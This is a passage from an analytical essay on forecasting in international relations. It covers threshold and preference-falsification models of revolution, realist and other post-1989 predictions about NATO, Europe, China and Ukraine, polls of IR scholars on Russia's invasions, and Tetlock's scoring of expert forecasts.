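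Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, people choose which side to support publicly by weighing the social rewards, which grow with the number of people on that side, against the discomfort of professing something they do not believe. The hope of a better government does not affect this choice, because one person among millions cannot expect to change the result.

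In Kuran's model, a person publicly supports the opposition once they expect enough others to do so, and the more they privately dislike the government, the fewer others they need. Supporting the government is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x) to them, and supporting the opposition is worth F(S) + N(x), where S is the share of people they expect to back the opposition and x, from 0 to 1, is how strongly they privately favour it. The functions f and F are the social rewards, N is the value of being honest, and all three are increasing. In the simplest case, where all three are linear with the same slope and f and F have the same intercept, the person switches when S reaches 1 − x. Someone with x = 0.9 switches when they expect 10% of people to back the opposition, and someone with x = 0.4 switches when they expect 60%.

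This switching point is the person's threshold, a concept that Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, had used to explain riots. A small version of his example shows why thresholds make forecasting hard. In a group of ten people, one will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on up to the most cautious, who will join only after the other nine. The first person's protest brings out the second, which brings out the third, and so on until all ten are protesting.

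If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the boldest person still protests, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so nobody joins. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, so an observer who knew the average almost exactly could not have told the two groups apart.

Granovetter imagined how reporters would describe two almost identical crowds of 100 people. They would describe one as a crowd of radicals, and the other as a troublemaker who broke a window while solid citizens looked on. He therefore warns against inferring what a group's members wanted from what the group did.

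In Eastern Europe nobody knew even the average opinion. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) notes that the Czechoslovak government commissioned opinion polls, but its bulletin reminded researchers that the results were "not even for your friends and acquaintances". He argues that East Europeans hid their feelings so well that they misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. After the governments fell, people revealed grievances they had hidden for years, which writers could use to make almost any theory of the revolution look convincing. Kuran predicts that revolutions will keep surprising the world.

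Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, challenge part of this reasoning. In Granovetter's model, people obey their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups whose members sometimes mistakenly join too early or hang back. A person with threshold T takes part with probability 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))), where L is the percentage of the group already taking part and a larger m means fewer mistakes. They mostly used values of m at which mistakes are uncommon. At m = 0.2, people depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average.

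Mistakes of this kind are enough to restart a stalled riot. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, with one rioter and nobody with a threshold of 1, the formula gives people with thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 chances of about 45%, 40% and 35% of joining at the next step, so at least one of them probably will, and others will follow. Macy and Evtushenko found that most of the unpredictability disappeared, and that chance behaviour had much stronger effects in larger groups.

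Macy and Evtushenko's simulations weaken the idea that tiny differences between people decide whether a revolution happens. But a forecaster would still need to know how strongly people want change, and Kuran's main point is that people hide this. Macy and Evtushenko do not claim that collective behaviour is predictable, and they list both the Arab Spring and the Soviet collapse among the surprises that their model might explain.

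Kuran's theory also covers only part of what happened. It fits the crowds in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the autumn of 1989 very well, but the hidden opinions of millions of East Europeans do little to explain why a handful of leaders in Moscow decided to cut the army and let the allied governments fall. Kuran does connect the crowds to Moscow, suggesting that if events had moved more slowly, Soviet conservatives might have had time to oust Gorbachev and send in the Red Army.

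### Ray and Russett on conditional prediction

James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett accept prediction as a test of theory, partly because nobody can adjust a prediction to fit an outcome that is still unknown. But they think critics such as Gaddis demanded the wrong kind. They use "prediction" only for conditional statements and call unconditional ones prophecies, such as the claim that the third world war will begin at 2 p.m. on 11 October 1997.

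Their best evidence is Russett's own forecast, which rests on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never fight one another. If the autocratic side in a confrontation becomes more democratic, tensions should therefore fall. In a 1981 textbook, Russett and Harvey Starr warned that liberalisation in the Soviet Union could revive separatist movements and lead to "the potential fissioning of the world's last great colonial empire". By mid-1988 Russett thought liberalisation more plausible, and wrote that a transformation of international relations begins when each side sees the other's government as truly reflecting the consent of its people.

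Roughly speaking, the Soviet Union began to democratize, then the rivalry ended, and then the republics seceded. On one widely used index, the Soviet Union's democracy score rose from 0 out of 10 in 1986 to 5 in 1989 and 7 in 1991. Wohlforth wrote in 1998 that this sequence was the basis for the only claim to predictive success that any IR theorist had made about the end of the Cold War.

The forecast would still not have helped a planner much in 1981, because Russett and Starr gave reasons to doubt that liberalisation would happen and no probability that it would. Suppose a reader thought that liberalisation had a 5% chance of happening, and that the rivalry had an 80% chance of ending within ten years with liberalisation and a 1% chance without it. The overall probability of the rivalry ending would be 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 5%. This reader would have had the right theory and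 still been 95% sure that the Cold War would last another ten years. The condition in a forecast like this may also never be met, as with the realist John Mearsheimer's 1990 warning about what would happen in Europe if both superpowers left.

Many people predicted that the Soviet Union would collapse or that the Cold War would end, and Wohlforth agrees with Ray and Russett that a theory earns credit only if the outcome came about in the way the theorist described. Ray and Russett's account therefore needs evidence that democratisation caused the rivalry to end. They use timing against Wohlforth's account, but timing is also a problem for theirs. The superpowers signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedom, gave the Soviet Union the worst possible score of 7 for both political rights and civil liberties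 in 1986, and by 1988 these had improved only to 6 and 5. The big political changes came later, so they may explain why the thaw lasted but cannot easily explain how it began.

Ray and Russett also wrote in 1996 that a move back towards autocracy in Russia would harm its relations with the United States. Russia did become more autocratic, and relations got much worse, although realists also expected friction, for different reasons.

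Their other evidence comes from Bueno de Mesquita's models, which his consulting firm combined with specialists' knowledge to forecast political decisions. The firm issued an assessment of the Soviet coup on 19 August 1991, while the coup was still under way, and shortly afterwards forecast the break-up of the Soviet Union, giving clients at most four months' notice. Bueno de Mesquita holds that combining models with specialists' knowledge is more reliable than using either alone.

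### Scenarios in place of predictions

Steven Bernstein, Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber drew a more radical conclusion in a 2000 article, "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems". Physicists can often isolate the few causes that matter, but in world politics many causes interact, chance events change outcomes, and people learn from the past and react to what others expect of them. The four scholars therefore doubted that general laws would ever predict particular cases, and proposed that IR scholars add scenarios to their usual methods.

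To write scenarios, analysts identify the main forces at work and the most important uncertainties, then build several stories about how these could combine. For each story they list early signs that events are moving in that direction, and they revise the stories as evidence comes in. In 1985, analysts using this method might have included a story in which a reforming Soviet leader loosened control of Eastern Europe, with one-sided troop withdrawals as an early sign. They would then have had a framework for interpreting Gorbachev's December 1988 speech, which seemed to come without warning.

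In *International studies in an unpredictable world*, Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues (2021), a team of 18 that included Wohlforth, checked whether the field had taken this advice. They did extensive further coding of a database of IR articles to classify the kinds of prediction in them. They mainly distinguished predictive generalisations, such as the claim that democracies do not fight each other, from predictions about a concrete situation, such as whether two named countries will clash over a particular island.

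Fomin and colleagues found that a growing number of IR articles offered predictions, but the share about concrete situations stayed small. Even fewer developed a narrative or named a period in which the event should happen, and most of the concrete predictions came from a specialised niche. They concluded that the criticism made in 2000 still applied. They add that the right kind of prediction depends on a scholar's aims, and many academics would reply that their job is to find general patterns. Still, a field that rarely predicts where and when events will happen cannot easily find out how good its forecasts are, and IR was in that position in 1989.

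Every detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely. If a scenario has five turns, each with a 70% chance given those before it, the chance that everything happens as described is about 17%. Authors who offer four scenarios without probabilities can also usually claim afterwards that one of them was close. The American intelligence agencies avoided this second problem in November 1990 by giving rough odds for each of their four Soviet scenarios.

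Some scholars also object to giving odds. Katzenstein (2025), in *Theories, Models, and Methods*, distinguishes risk, where people can calculate the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. He criticises "p(doom)", Silicon Valley's term for the probability that AI will destroy humanity, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction within thirty years if the AI industry remains unregulated. Katzenstein thinks such figures express a fear of the unknown in the comforting language of calculable risk. His other example of uncertainty is an essay in which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wrote shortly before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 that the Middle East was quieter than it had been for decades.

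Katzenstein has a point about Hinton's 10%, since there are no past cases to check it against. But Sullivan gave no number when he made his misjudgement. If he had stated a probability that the quiet would last another year, readers would at least have known how much reassurance he meant to give.

### What each diagnosis implies for a new domain

Several of these diagnoses can be true together because they concern different parts of what happened. Kuran's theory fits the crowds of 1989, and Wohlforth's fits the leaders who decided not to stop them. But when forecasters turn to a subject with no track record, each diagnosis suggests a different way to direct their effort and a different level of confidence.

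| Diagnosis | If it is right, then in a new domain |
|---|---|
| The scientific ambition was mistaken (Gaddis) | Formal models and general laws will forecast no better than informed historical judgement |
| Scholars asked the wrong questions (Hopf, Singer) | Forecasters should look for outcomes that nobody is studying, especially the end of a situation that everyone takes for granted |
| Realism was wrong (Lebow, Koslowski and Kratochwil) | Forecasts that treat rivalry as unavoidable are too confident, because leaders can change their aims and the rules |
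| Realism can explain the retreat (Wohlforth) | Shifts in relative power indicate the pressures on leaders, but forecasters must estimate separately how leaders will respond |
| Specialists misread the Soviet system (Cox) | Detailed knowledge of the countries and organisations involved matters more than the choice of grand theory |
| People hid their opinions (Kuran) | Forecasters may be able to tell that a system is fragile, but not when it will break |
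| Good theory predicts conditionally (Ray and Russett) | Theorists can say what follows if a condition holds, and someone must then estimate how likely the condition is |
| General laws cannot settle particular cases (Bernstein and colleagues) | Analysts should write several scenarios, watch for early signs of each, and revise them often |

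## How did grand-theory predictions made after 1989 turn out?

Several theorists published forecasts after 1989, despite knowing how badly the field had just done. The realist John Mearsheimer was one of the most explicit. In *Back to the Future* (1990), he argued that predictions of events about to happen are the best tests of a theory, because they make clear in advance what its users expected. He added that hindsight would undoubtedly reveal mistakes in his own predictions.

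### Europe after the Cold War

Mearsheimer applied the neorealist case for bipolarity to Europe just as its bipolar order was about to end. In his scenario, the Soviet Union withdraws all its forces from Eastern Europe, American and British troops go home, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, stop working as alliances. Europe would then have about five major powers: Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy. He thought the following decades would probably be less violent than 1900–45 but "substantially more prone to violence than the past 45 years".

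He called the spread of nuclear weapons within Europe the most likely outcome and expected governments to manage it badly. The best he hoped for was that Germany alone would acquire them. He thought Germany might use force against Poland, Czechoslovakia or even Austria if Europe gave up nuclear weapons altogether. He also thought Hungary and Romania might fight over the Hungarian minority in Transylvania.

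None of these things happened. Hungary and Romania signed a treaty in 1996 and later joined NATO. No further European country has built nuclear weapons, and the large states of Western Europe have not fought one another.

Measured by deaths, however, Mearsheimer was right. He counted two conflicts in Europe between 1945 and 1990, the Soviet intervention in Hungary and the war in Cyprus, and put their combined toll at no more than 15,000. The war in Bosnia in the 1990s killed about 100,000 people, and Russia's war against Ukraine has killed several times more. He left out the Greek civil war of 1946–49, which killed tens of thousands, but including it would not change the result. But he put European deaths in the two world wars at some 50 million, so almost any toll between 15,000 and that figure would have fitted his forecast.

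Mearsheimer has more trouble passing Wohlforth's test, which also covers how the outcome came about. He expected wars to grow out of rivalry among several major powers after American troops had left Europe. But the Bosnian war grew out of the break-up of Yugoslavia, and Russia attacked Ukraine while American troops were still in Europe. The dissolution of the Soviet Union created both Russia and Ukraine, whose war is the deadliest in Europe since 1945. Mearsheimer had said in a footnote that the dissolution would bring different and additional dangers, but he did not explore them in detail.

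Other realists disagreed. *Primed for Peace*, which Van Evera published a few months later in the same journal, called Mearsheimer "a qualified pessimist". Van Evera was much more hopeful about Western Europe, where he thought the domestic causes of earlier wars had largely disappeared, and saw the main danger in the East. His forecast has held up better. Both men worried about security competition under anarchy, so their shared theory cannot have determined which forecast to make.

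### A condition that never came true

Poast's 2023 article *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* defends Mearsheimer's forecast. Poast concedes that the Western and Central European powers did not go back to fighting each other. But the forecast depended on NATO dissolving, and NATO instead grew, adding Hungary, the Czech Republic and Poland in 1999. Poast thinks good theories produce such conditional claims, and concludes that the forecast was "actually quite accurate".

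Poast is right that peace in Western Europe does not refute Mearsheimer's forecast, because NATO survived. But NATO's survival also means the forecast was never tested, so it cannot be called accurate. By Poast's reasoning, a 1990 forecast that Europe would enjoy perfect harmony if NATO dissolved would have been just as accurate as Mearsheimer's.

Mearsheimer also derived the condition from the same theory rather than simply assuming it. He called the Soviet threat the glue that held NATO together, and wrote that without it the United States "is likely to abandon the Continent". In the footnote on NATO that Poast relies on, he wrote that a united Germany was likely to reject the alliance in its existing form. Once Soviet troops had left, these were plain predictions, and they were wrong.

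In another footnote he allowed for a different future, "also quite likely", in which some Soviet forces stayed in Eastern Europe and some American forces therefore stayed in Germany. Neither scenario included the actual outcome, in which the last Russian troops left Germany in 1994 and the Americans stayed. Someone who believed that alliances exist to meet threats had little reason to consider that combination.

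Part of Mearsheimer's condition did come true in the East. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and for most of the decade Poland, Hungary and Romania had no alliance to protect them. He had thought the region's minor powers would have strong incentives to acquire nuclear weapons, but none of the three did, and they did not fight one another. His defenders can plausibly reply that these countries behaved well because they hoped to join NATO, but nobody can check what they would have done without that hope.

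The usefulness of a conditional forecast depends on who is using it. Suppose a reader in 1990 accepted that the risk of war between major European powers was 50% if American troops left and 5% if they stayed. The overall risk would have been 32% if the reader thought the troops had a 60% chance of leaving, and 9.5% if the reader thought the chance was 10%. A Polish official planning for the 1990s, who could not decide where American troops went, would have needed the probability that they would leave, which Mearsheimer did not give.

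An American official could have made better use of the forecast. Someone deciding whether to withdraw needs to know the gap between 50% and 5%, but not the probability of withdrawal, because that decision is theirs. Mearsheimer did advise the United States not to withdraw fully. If American leaders had stayed for his reasons, his forecast would have helped prevent the outcome he warned of. But they had other reasons to stay, and he expected Washington to ignore most of his advice.

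### NATO, Japan and the return of balance

Waltz reached similar conclusions about the whole world in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993). He argued that Russia's decline had left no state to check the United States, and that balance-of-power theory predicted that other states would do so, alone or together. He named Germany or a West European state, Japan and China as possible great powers. He wrote that "NATO's days are not numbered, but its years are", and thought that Germany and Japan would probably acquire nuclear weapons "in due course".

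NATO had 16 members when Waltz wrote and has 32 now, and neither Germany nor Japan has nuclear weapons. "In due course" sets no deadline, so a defender can always say it is too early to judge. The former secretary of state Henry Kissinger made a more useful forecast in April 2023, when he said that the Japanese were "heading towards becoming a nuclear power in five years", as quoted in The National Interest's *Japan Is Destined to Have Nuclear Weapons*. That can be checked in April 2028. Japan has been rearming. Griffith University's *Japan is back… again. This time as a Great Power?* describes a plan to bring forward its target of spending 2% of GDP on defence to 2026, but doubts that an indebted country with a shrinking population can sustain that spending.

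In a 2000 article, Waltz acknowledged that NATO had survived and grown "contrary to expectations inferred from realist theories". But he maintained that his forecast had come true "in a basic sense", because the alliance no longer had an enemy to guarantee its members against. Since 2022, NATO's members have clearly identified Russia as a state they need protection from. Waltz explained the alliance's survival by Washington's wish to keep a grip on European policy. That may be a good explanation, but his 1993 forecast was about whether NATO would last, and in 2000 he judged it by whether NATO still had its old purpose. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts often defend failed forecasts in ways like this.

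Another forecast in Waltz's article has held up well. He warned that expanding NATO would weaken Russia's liberals and push the country towards China, more so the further the alliance moved into former Soviet territory. He noted with concern that an American visitor had already told Ukraine in 1998 to prepare for membership by 2010. NATO did move into former Soviet territory when it admitted the three Baltic states in 2004, and Russia did move much closer to China, but whether the expansion caused that move is still in dispute.

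Christopher Layne, another realist, made a riskier forecast in 1993 because he gave dates. He predicted that American dominance would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010. According to *Unrest Assured* (2011), the prevailing argument throughout the 1990s was that unipolarity would not last.

In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne wrote of his own and Waltz's forecasts, "Obviously, these predictions were wrong." He gave three reasons. Middle-ranking powers had felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. All the likely challengers (Russia, China, Germany and Japan) had internal problems. And states find it harder to balance against a power that is already dominant than to stop one that is still rising. Wohlforth had argued in 1999 that the United States was so far ahead in power that a counterweight would be prohibitively expensive.

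Layne still believed his reasoning was correct, and thought China's rise might gradually be fulfilling the forecast. He conceded that balance-of-power theory is good at predicting that a balance will eventually form but cannot predict how long it will take, which seriously limits its use for planning. A government that planned in 1993 for several rival great powers by 2010 would have spent at least 17 years preparing for the wrong world.

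Mearsheimer's forecast about China is the best the realists made. In his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, he argued that if China kept growing richer, it would seek to dominate its region and the United States would try to stop it. American policy at the time rested on a different theory. According to the Centre for Independent Studies' *The New Cold War*, Washington helped China grow wealthier because it believed China would become a democracy and a responsible member of the international order. China did grow, but it did not become a democracy, and the two countries are now rivals in trade, technology and arms. Unlike his forecast about Europe, this one was tested, because its condition was met, and it held up. Mearsheimer later called the rivalry inevitable, a stronger claim that a single case cannot support.

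### Fukuyama and Huntington

The best-known forecasts of the period came from writers who thought ideas or culture mattered more than the distribution of power. Francis Fukuyama, then a US State Department official, published "The End of History?" in the summer of 1989, before the Berlin Wall opened. Mearsheimer lists it among works built on the idea of a democratic peace.

Fukuyama suggested that Western liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. He expected terrorism and nationalist conflicts to continue, and said that liberalism had won mainly in the realm of ideas and would prevail in the material world only in the long run. Because he gave no date, the claim is very hard to refute. For the first 15 years, events fit it well, as democracy spread across Eastern Europe and beyond. But Freedom House then recorded more countries losing freedom than gaining it in every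 year from 2006 to 2024. Fukuyama could reply that no rival ideology has replaced liberalism in the way communism once promised to.

Some of his narrower judgements are easier to check. He thought that the large states capable of fighting large wars over ideology or territory appeared to be "passing from the scene". Russia's invasion of Ukraine counts against this. He also thought that the new China "far more resembles Gaullist France than pre-World War I Germany", meaning that it was a proud and awkward power but not an expansionist one. Few of China's neighbours would now agree.

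The Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington replied to this optimism in 1993 with "The Clash of Civilizations?". He divided the world into seven or eight civilisations, including the Western, Islamic, Confucian and Slavic-Orthodox, and forecast that the "dominating source of conflict will be cultural". His claim was easier to test than Fukuyama's, because researchers can sort pairs of countries by whether they share a civilisation and count how often each kind of pair clashes.

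Bruce Russett, whose forecast about Soviet liberalisation had come closest before 1989, tested Huntington's claim with John Oneal and Michaelene Cox in 2000, using data on military disputes between 1950 and 1992. After accounting for distance, relative power, alliances, democracy and trade, they found that pairs of states from different civilisations were no more likely to clash than other pairs. Disputes between civilisations also became less common as the Cold War waned. Huntington answered that he had been writing about the world after the Cold War, which their data barely covered. The objection was fair, but in 2002 Giacomo Chiozza extended the analysis to 1997 and still found that pairs from different civilisations were no more prone to conflict. Neither study covers the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which many readers thought had proved Huntington right.

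### Forecasts about Ukraine

Huntington and Mearsheimer wrote about Ukraine in the summer of 1993 and reached opposite conclusions. Huntington observed that Ukrainians and Russians were Slavic, mainly Orthodox peoples with centuries of close ties. If civilisation was what counted, he wrote, the likelihood of violence between them "should be low". Mearsheimer, in "The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent", argued that Russia might try to reconquer Ukraine, that no Western state would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee, and that only nuclear weapons could reliably protect it.

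Mearsheimer was right about the danger and the guarantees. But he thought Ukraine was unlikely to hand over the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory to Russia, the state it feared most. Ukraine agreed to do so within a year and had transferred the last of them by 1996. In exchange it received money, fuel for its power stations and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. His theory led him to forecast correctly what would happen to a Ukraine without nuclear weapons, but not what its leaders would decide.

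Mearsheimer published "Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault" in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. He blamed the crisis on the expansion of NATO and the European Union, and argued that Russia would wreck Ukraine before it let the country become a Western stronghold. He also argued that Russia was too weak to conquer Ukraine easily, and that President Vladimir Putin surely understood that trying to subdue it would be like "swallowing a porcupine". In February 2022 Putin sent an army towards Kyiv, but it failed to take the city. Mearsheimer was right that Russia would do Ukraine great harm and that conquest would be hard, but wrong that Putin understood the difficulty.

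If we take "likely" to mean 70%, we can roughly score the realist forecasts. The table compares the scores of six of them with those of an imaginary forecaster who gave every change a 10% chance. Lower scores are better.

| Realist forecast | Time frame given | Outcome by 2026 | Score at 70% | Rival's score at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO breaks up or fades away | Years | No | 0.49 | 0.01 |
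| Nuclear weapons spread to more European states | None | No | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Japan acquires nuclear weapons | "In due course" | No | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Multipolarity returns | 2000–2010 | No | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Europe is more violent than in 1945–90 | Decades | Yes | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| China and the United States become rivals | As China grows | Yes | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The realists average 0.36 and the rival 0.28. Both would have done better by saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The averages mean little by themselves because the list is short and contains forecasts that became famous. The pattern of successes and failures is more informative. Realists did well when they forecast that conflict would persist or return. They did badly when they forecast that particular governments would respond by leaving an alliance, building a nuclear bomb or forming a coalition against the United States.

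### What scholars expected Russia to do

The Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary regularly polls IR scholars at American universities about future events, which gives a broader view of what the field expects.

Between 24 and 27 February 2014, during the upheaval in Ukraine, TRIP asked scholars whether Russian forces would intervene. Only 14% of 905 said yes. On 28 February, Russian forces controlled an airport in Crimea. A political scientist who analysed the responses for Good Authority, a site where scholars write about current politics, found that specialists in security or in Russia and Eastern Europe did somewhat better than the rest, and that scholars at the 25 most prestigious institutions did worst.

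Accuracy also varied by school of thought. Scholars who belonged to none were the most likely to be right, closely followed by realists. Liberals did poorly and often answered no, while constructivists tended to answer that they did not know. In a statistical analysis that considered several characteristics together, only being a liberal and working at a top institution were clearly associated with failing to predict the intervention.

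This is weak evidence for realism. Anyone who expects military action in every crisis would have been right about Crimea, as the Good Authority analysis points out. The subgroups were also small, and even in the most accurate one, most scholars did not foresee the intervention.

They did better the next time. Entringer Garcia Blanes, Powers and colleagues (2022), in *Poll*, reported the answers of 362 scholars between 16 December 2021 and 27 January 2022, when Russia had more than 100,000 troops near the Ukrainian border. The question was whether Russia would, in the next year, use military force against Ukrainian forces or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* gives the exact split:

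| Answer | Scholars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 203 | 56.1% |
| No | 73 | 20.2% |
| Do not know | 86 | 23.8% |

Among specialists in international security, 62% said yes, compared with 51% of other scholars. Expertise in the region made almost no difference, as 60% of specialists in Russia or Eastern Europe said yes and so did 58% of the others. The answers barely changed over the six weeks, even though the news changed during that time.

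The share who said yes is not a probability, because all 362 scholars might have said yes if each had thought the chance was only 55%. TRIP also asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues 2022) gives the final results, in which about half chose 7 or higher. But these ratings can't be scored as forecasts.

The question's wording matters more. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, objects that a small extra operation in the Donbas, the part of eastern Ukraine where fighting had gone on since 2014, would have been enough to make "yes" correct. Many people expected this, and nobody asked the scholars about a full-scale invasion. The blog adds that the regional specialists were behind two Washington Post journalists, who had already reported on 3 December that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops.

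Experts who did write about a full-scale invasion mostly thought it unlikely. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, surveyed prominent forecasts from late 2021 until the invasion and found that most rested on a cost-benefit argument. These forecasters reasoned that the Russian regime would not invade because heavy casualties, a hostile occupation, sanctions and isolation would weaken it at home. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, used this reasoning to call an invasion very unlikely. Mearsheimer used the same reasoning in his porcupine argument.

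The forecasters were right about the harm an invasion would do to Russia, and right that Moscow had plenty of information about it. Driedger and Polianskii identify two things the forecasters missed. The Russian leadership had become more willing to take risks with each operation since the mid-2000s, from Georgia in 2008 to Crimea in 2014 and then the whole of Ukraine. It was also far too confident in its own judgement. It did not move its reserves out of Western institutions before the attack, and when the West froze them, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that nobody could have predicted such sanctions.

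A cost-benefit argument is compatible with both points, since it only requires leaders to act on what they believe. But forecasters then have to estimate those beliefs, and the forecasters of 2021 used their own estimates of the costs instead of Putin's. Driedger and Polianskii admit that they too had thought an invasion unlikely. They report that the better forecasts considered several causes, stated their assumptions and gave more cautious odds. They focused on prominent English-language writing and judged it after the invasion, so their findings about what worked are suggestive at best.

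A few analysts foresaw the war. In late January 2022, the military analyst Michael Kofman wrote that "a large war in Europe is likely", though he said he debated parts of his own case every day (Russia Matters, *Parsing the Evidence*, 2022). Marginal Revolution also credits Samuel Charap of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with foreseeing the war in autumn 2021.

Most experts then misjudged the war itself. In a study of 181 publications, discussed in The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), the military historians Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien found that analysts had compared numbers of aircraft and tanks and concluded that Ukraine stood no chance. Most of the analysis came from ten to twenty people, none of whom had done serious research on the Ukrainian army. Experts did not become noticeably more cautious afterward.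 When *Foreign Affairs* asked 73 experts in January 2023 whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory, 44 rated their confidence at 7 out of 10 or higher.

### What scholars got right

Scholars' successful predictions attract less attention. *Scholarly (Over)confidence and Global Predictions* (Donovan 2019), by a student researcher at TRIP, collects several. In 2015, 72% of scholars thought a violent confrontation in the South China Sea unlikely over the next five years, and no war broke out there. That year, 76% expected Greece to keep the euro, and it did. In another poll, 61% expected the United States to maintain military aid to Egypt, and the aid hardly changed.

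The South China Sea forecast is less impressive in its original form. Scanlon (2019), another TRIP student, gives the wording in *A Look Back at Past Predictions*. The question asked scholars to rate the likelihood of violent confrontation from 0 to 10. The 72% are those who answered 5 or less, so a scholar who thought violence was as likely as not counts as having predicted peace. The question did not define "violent confrontation", so it is unclear whether the term covers an incident in April 2020, a few months before the five years were up, when Vietnam accused China of ramming and sinking one of its fishing boats.

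Scanlon and Donovan even score the same forecast in opposite ways. In 2015, 64% of scholars expected Iran to comply with inspections under its nuclear agreement. Scanlon counts this as a mistake because Iran refused inspectors access to military sites in 2017. Donovan counts it as a success because the inspectors still reported in 2019 that Iran was complying. Both wrote for the same project, about four months apart. If TRIP had specified in 2015 whose finding would decide the question, only one of these scores could have been correct.

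These successes were also all forecasts that things would stay roughly as they were. Someone who knew nothing about Greece or Egypt and always bet against change would have got them right too.

The scholars did better in the poll of December 2021 and January 2022. TRIP asked about half of the respondents about Russia and the others whether China would use force against Taiwan in the next year. In the final figures, 56% of those who answered the question about Russia said it would attack, and 11% of those who answered the question about China said it would. Russia attacked and China did not. Two cases are very few, and Russia's military buildup was visible in commercial satellite images. But the scholars' answers differed between the two cases, whereas a forecaster who always bet against change would have answered no to both questions.

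## What did Tetlock find when he scored expert forecasts?

Philip Tetlock began scoring experts because of the Cold War. In 1984 he was 30 and by far the most junior member of a committee on American-Soviet relations. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) describes how he listened to renowned specialists make confident predictions that contradicted one another and remain unmoved by counterarguments. According to *Ignore confident forecasters* (Brand, 2007), liberals were sure that Reagan was dangerous and conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. After Gorbachev's reforms proved both camps wrong, each found reasons why it had been right all along.

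Tetlock collected forecasts that experts could not reinterpret later. He spent about twenty years on the project and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

### How he scored the experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, among them political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Most had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years of experience. They made forecasts both inside and outside their specialties, so Tetlock could compare regional specialists with equally educated outsiders, whom he called dilettantes.

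A typical question had three possible outcomes. Experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, and the ratings were meant to add up to 10. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election. Another question offered three ranges of economic growth: below 1.75%, 1.75% to 3.25%, and above 3.25%. Most forecasts looked one, three or five years ahead.

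Sources differ on the number of forecasts. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, give 82,361, while Advisor Perspectives' *No More Stupid Forecasts* (2011) gives 27,450, which other writers round to 28,000. The larger number is almost exactly three times the smaller, so it most likely counts every probability the experts gave, while the smaller counts the questions they answered. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* supports this by calling the 82,361 "probability estimates". On the smaller count, each expert answered about 97 questions.

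Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination, and compared the experts with several mechanical rules. The simplest rule gave each of the three outcomes a one-third chance. He called it the chimp, after the joke about a chimpanzee throwing darts.

An expert can know much more than the chimp and still score worse. Suppose an expert picks the right one of three outcomes half the time, but always gives the favourite 80% and the others 10% each. The score is the sum of the squared gaps for the three outcomes, so lower is better. The expert scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong, for an average of 0.76. The chimp, which gives each outcome a one-third chance, always scores 0.67. An expert with the same knowledge who gave the favourite 50% and the others 25% each would average 0.625 and beat the chimp. So a comparison with chance tests both how much experts know and whether they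 recognise the limits of their knowledge.

### Who beat whom

Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives the ranking from Tetlock's book, on a scale where higher is better and the average expert scores zero. Tetlock used "hedgehog" for an expert who applies one big idea everywhere and "fox" for one who draws on many small ones, labels that come from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
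|---|---|
| Statistical models that use past values of several variables | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's recent trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of the same trend | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0.00 |
| Base rates from the whole period, including the years being forecast | 0.00 |
| Chance (the chimp) | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, in two versions | −0.025 and −0.045 |

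The best human forecasters could hardly predict more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs predicted less than 7%. The statistical models predicted 47% on average.

Base rates did surprisingly badly. Rules that used frequencies from the recent past did worse than chance, probably because the frequencies changed. Even a rule that used frequencies from the forecast period itself, which no real forecaster could have known, only matched the average expert. Extrapolation did better because it started from what was happening in each country, not from an average of many countries.

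The advantage of the statistical models is harder to interpret. In *Book review* (2006), Bayesian Investor asks how Tetlock could have built a numerical series for an event like the end of apartheid, as he could for inflation. The models' advantage is probably clearest for things governments measure every year. Extrapolation would have failed badly on the events of 1989, because a rule that always predicts more of the same misses every turning point. It beat the experts on average because turning points are rare and the experts predicted too many of them.

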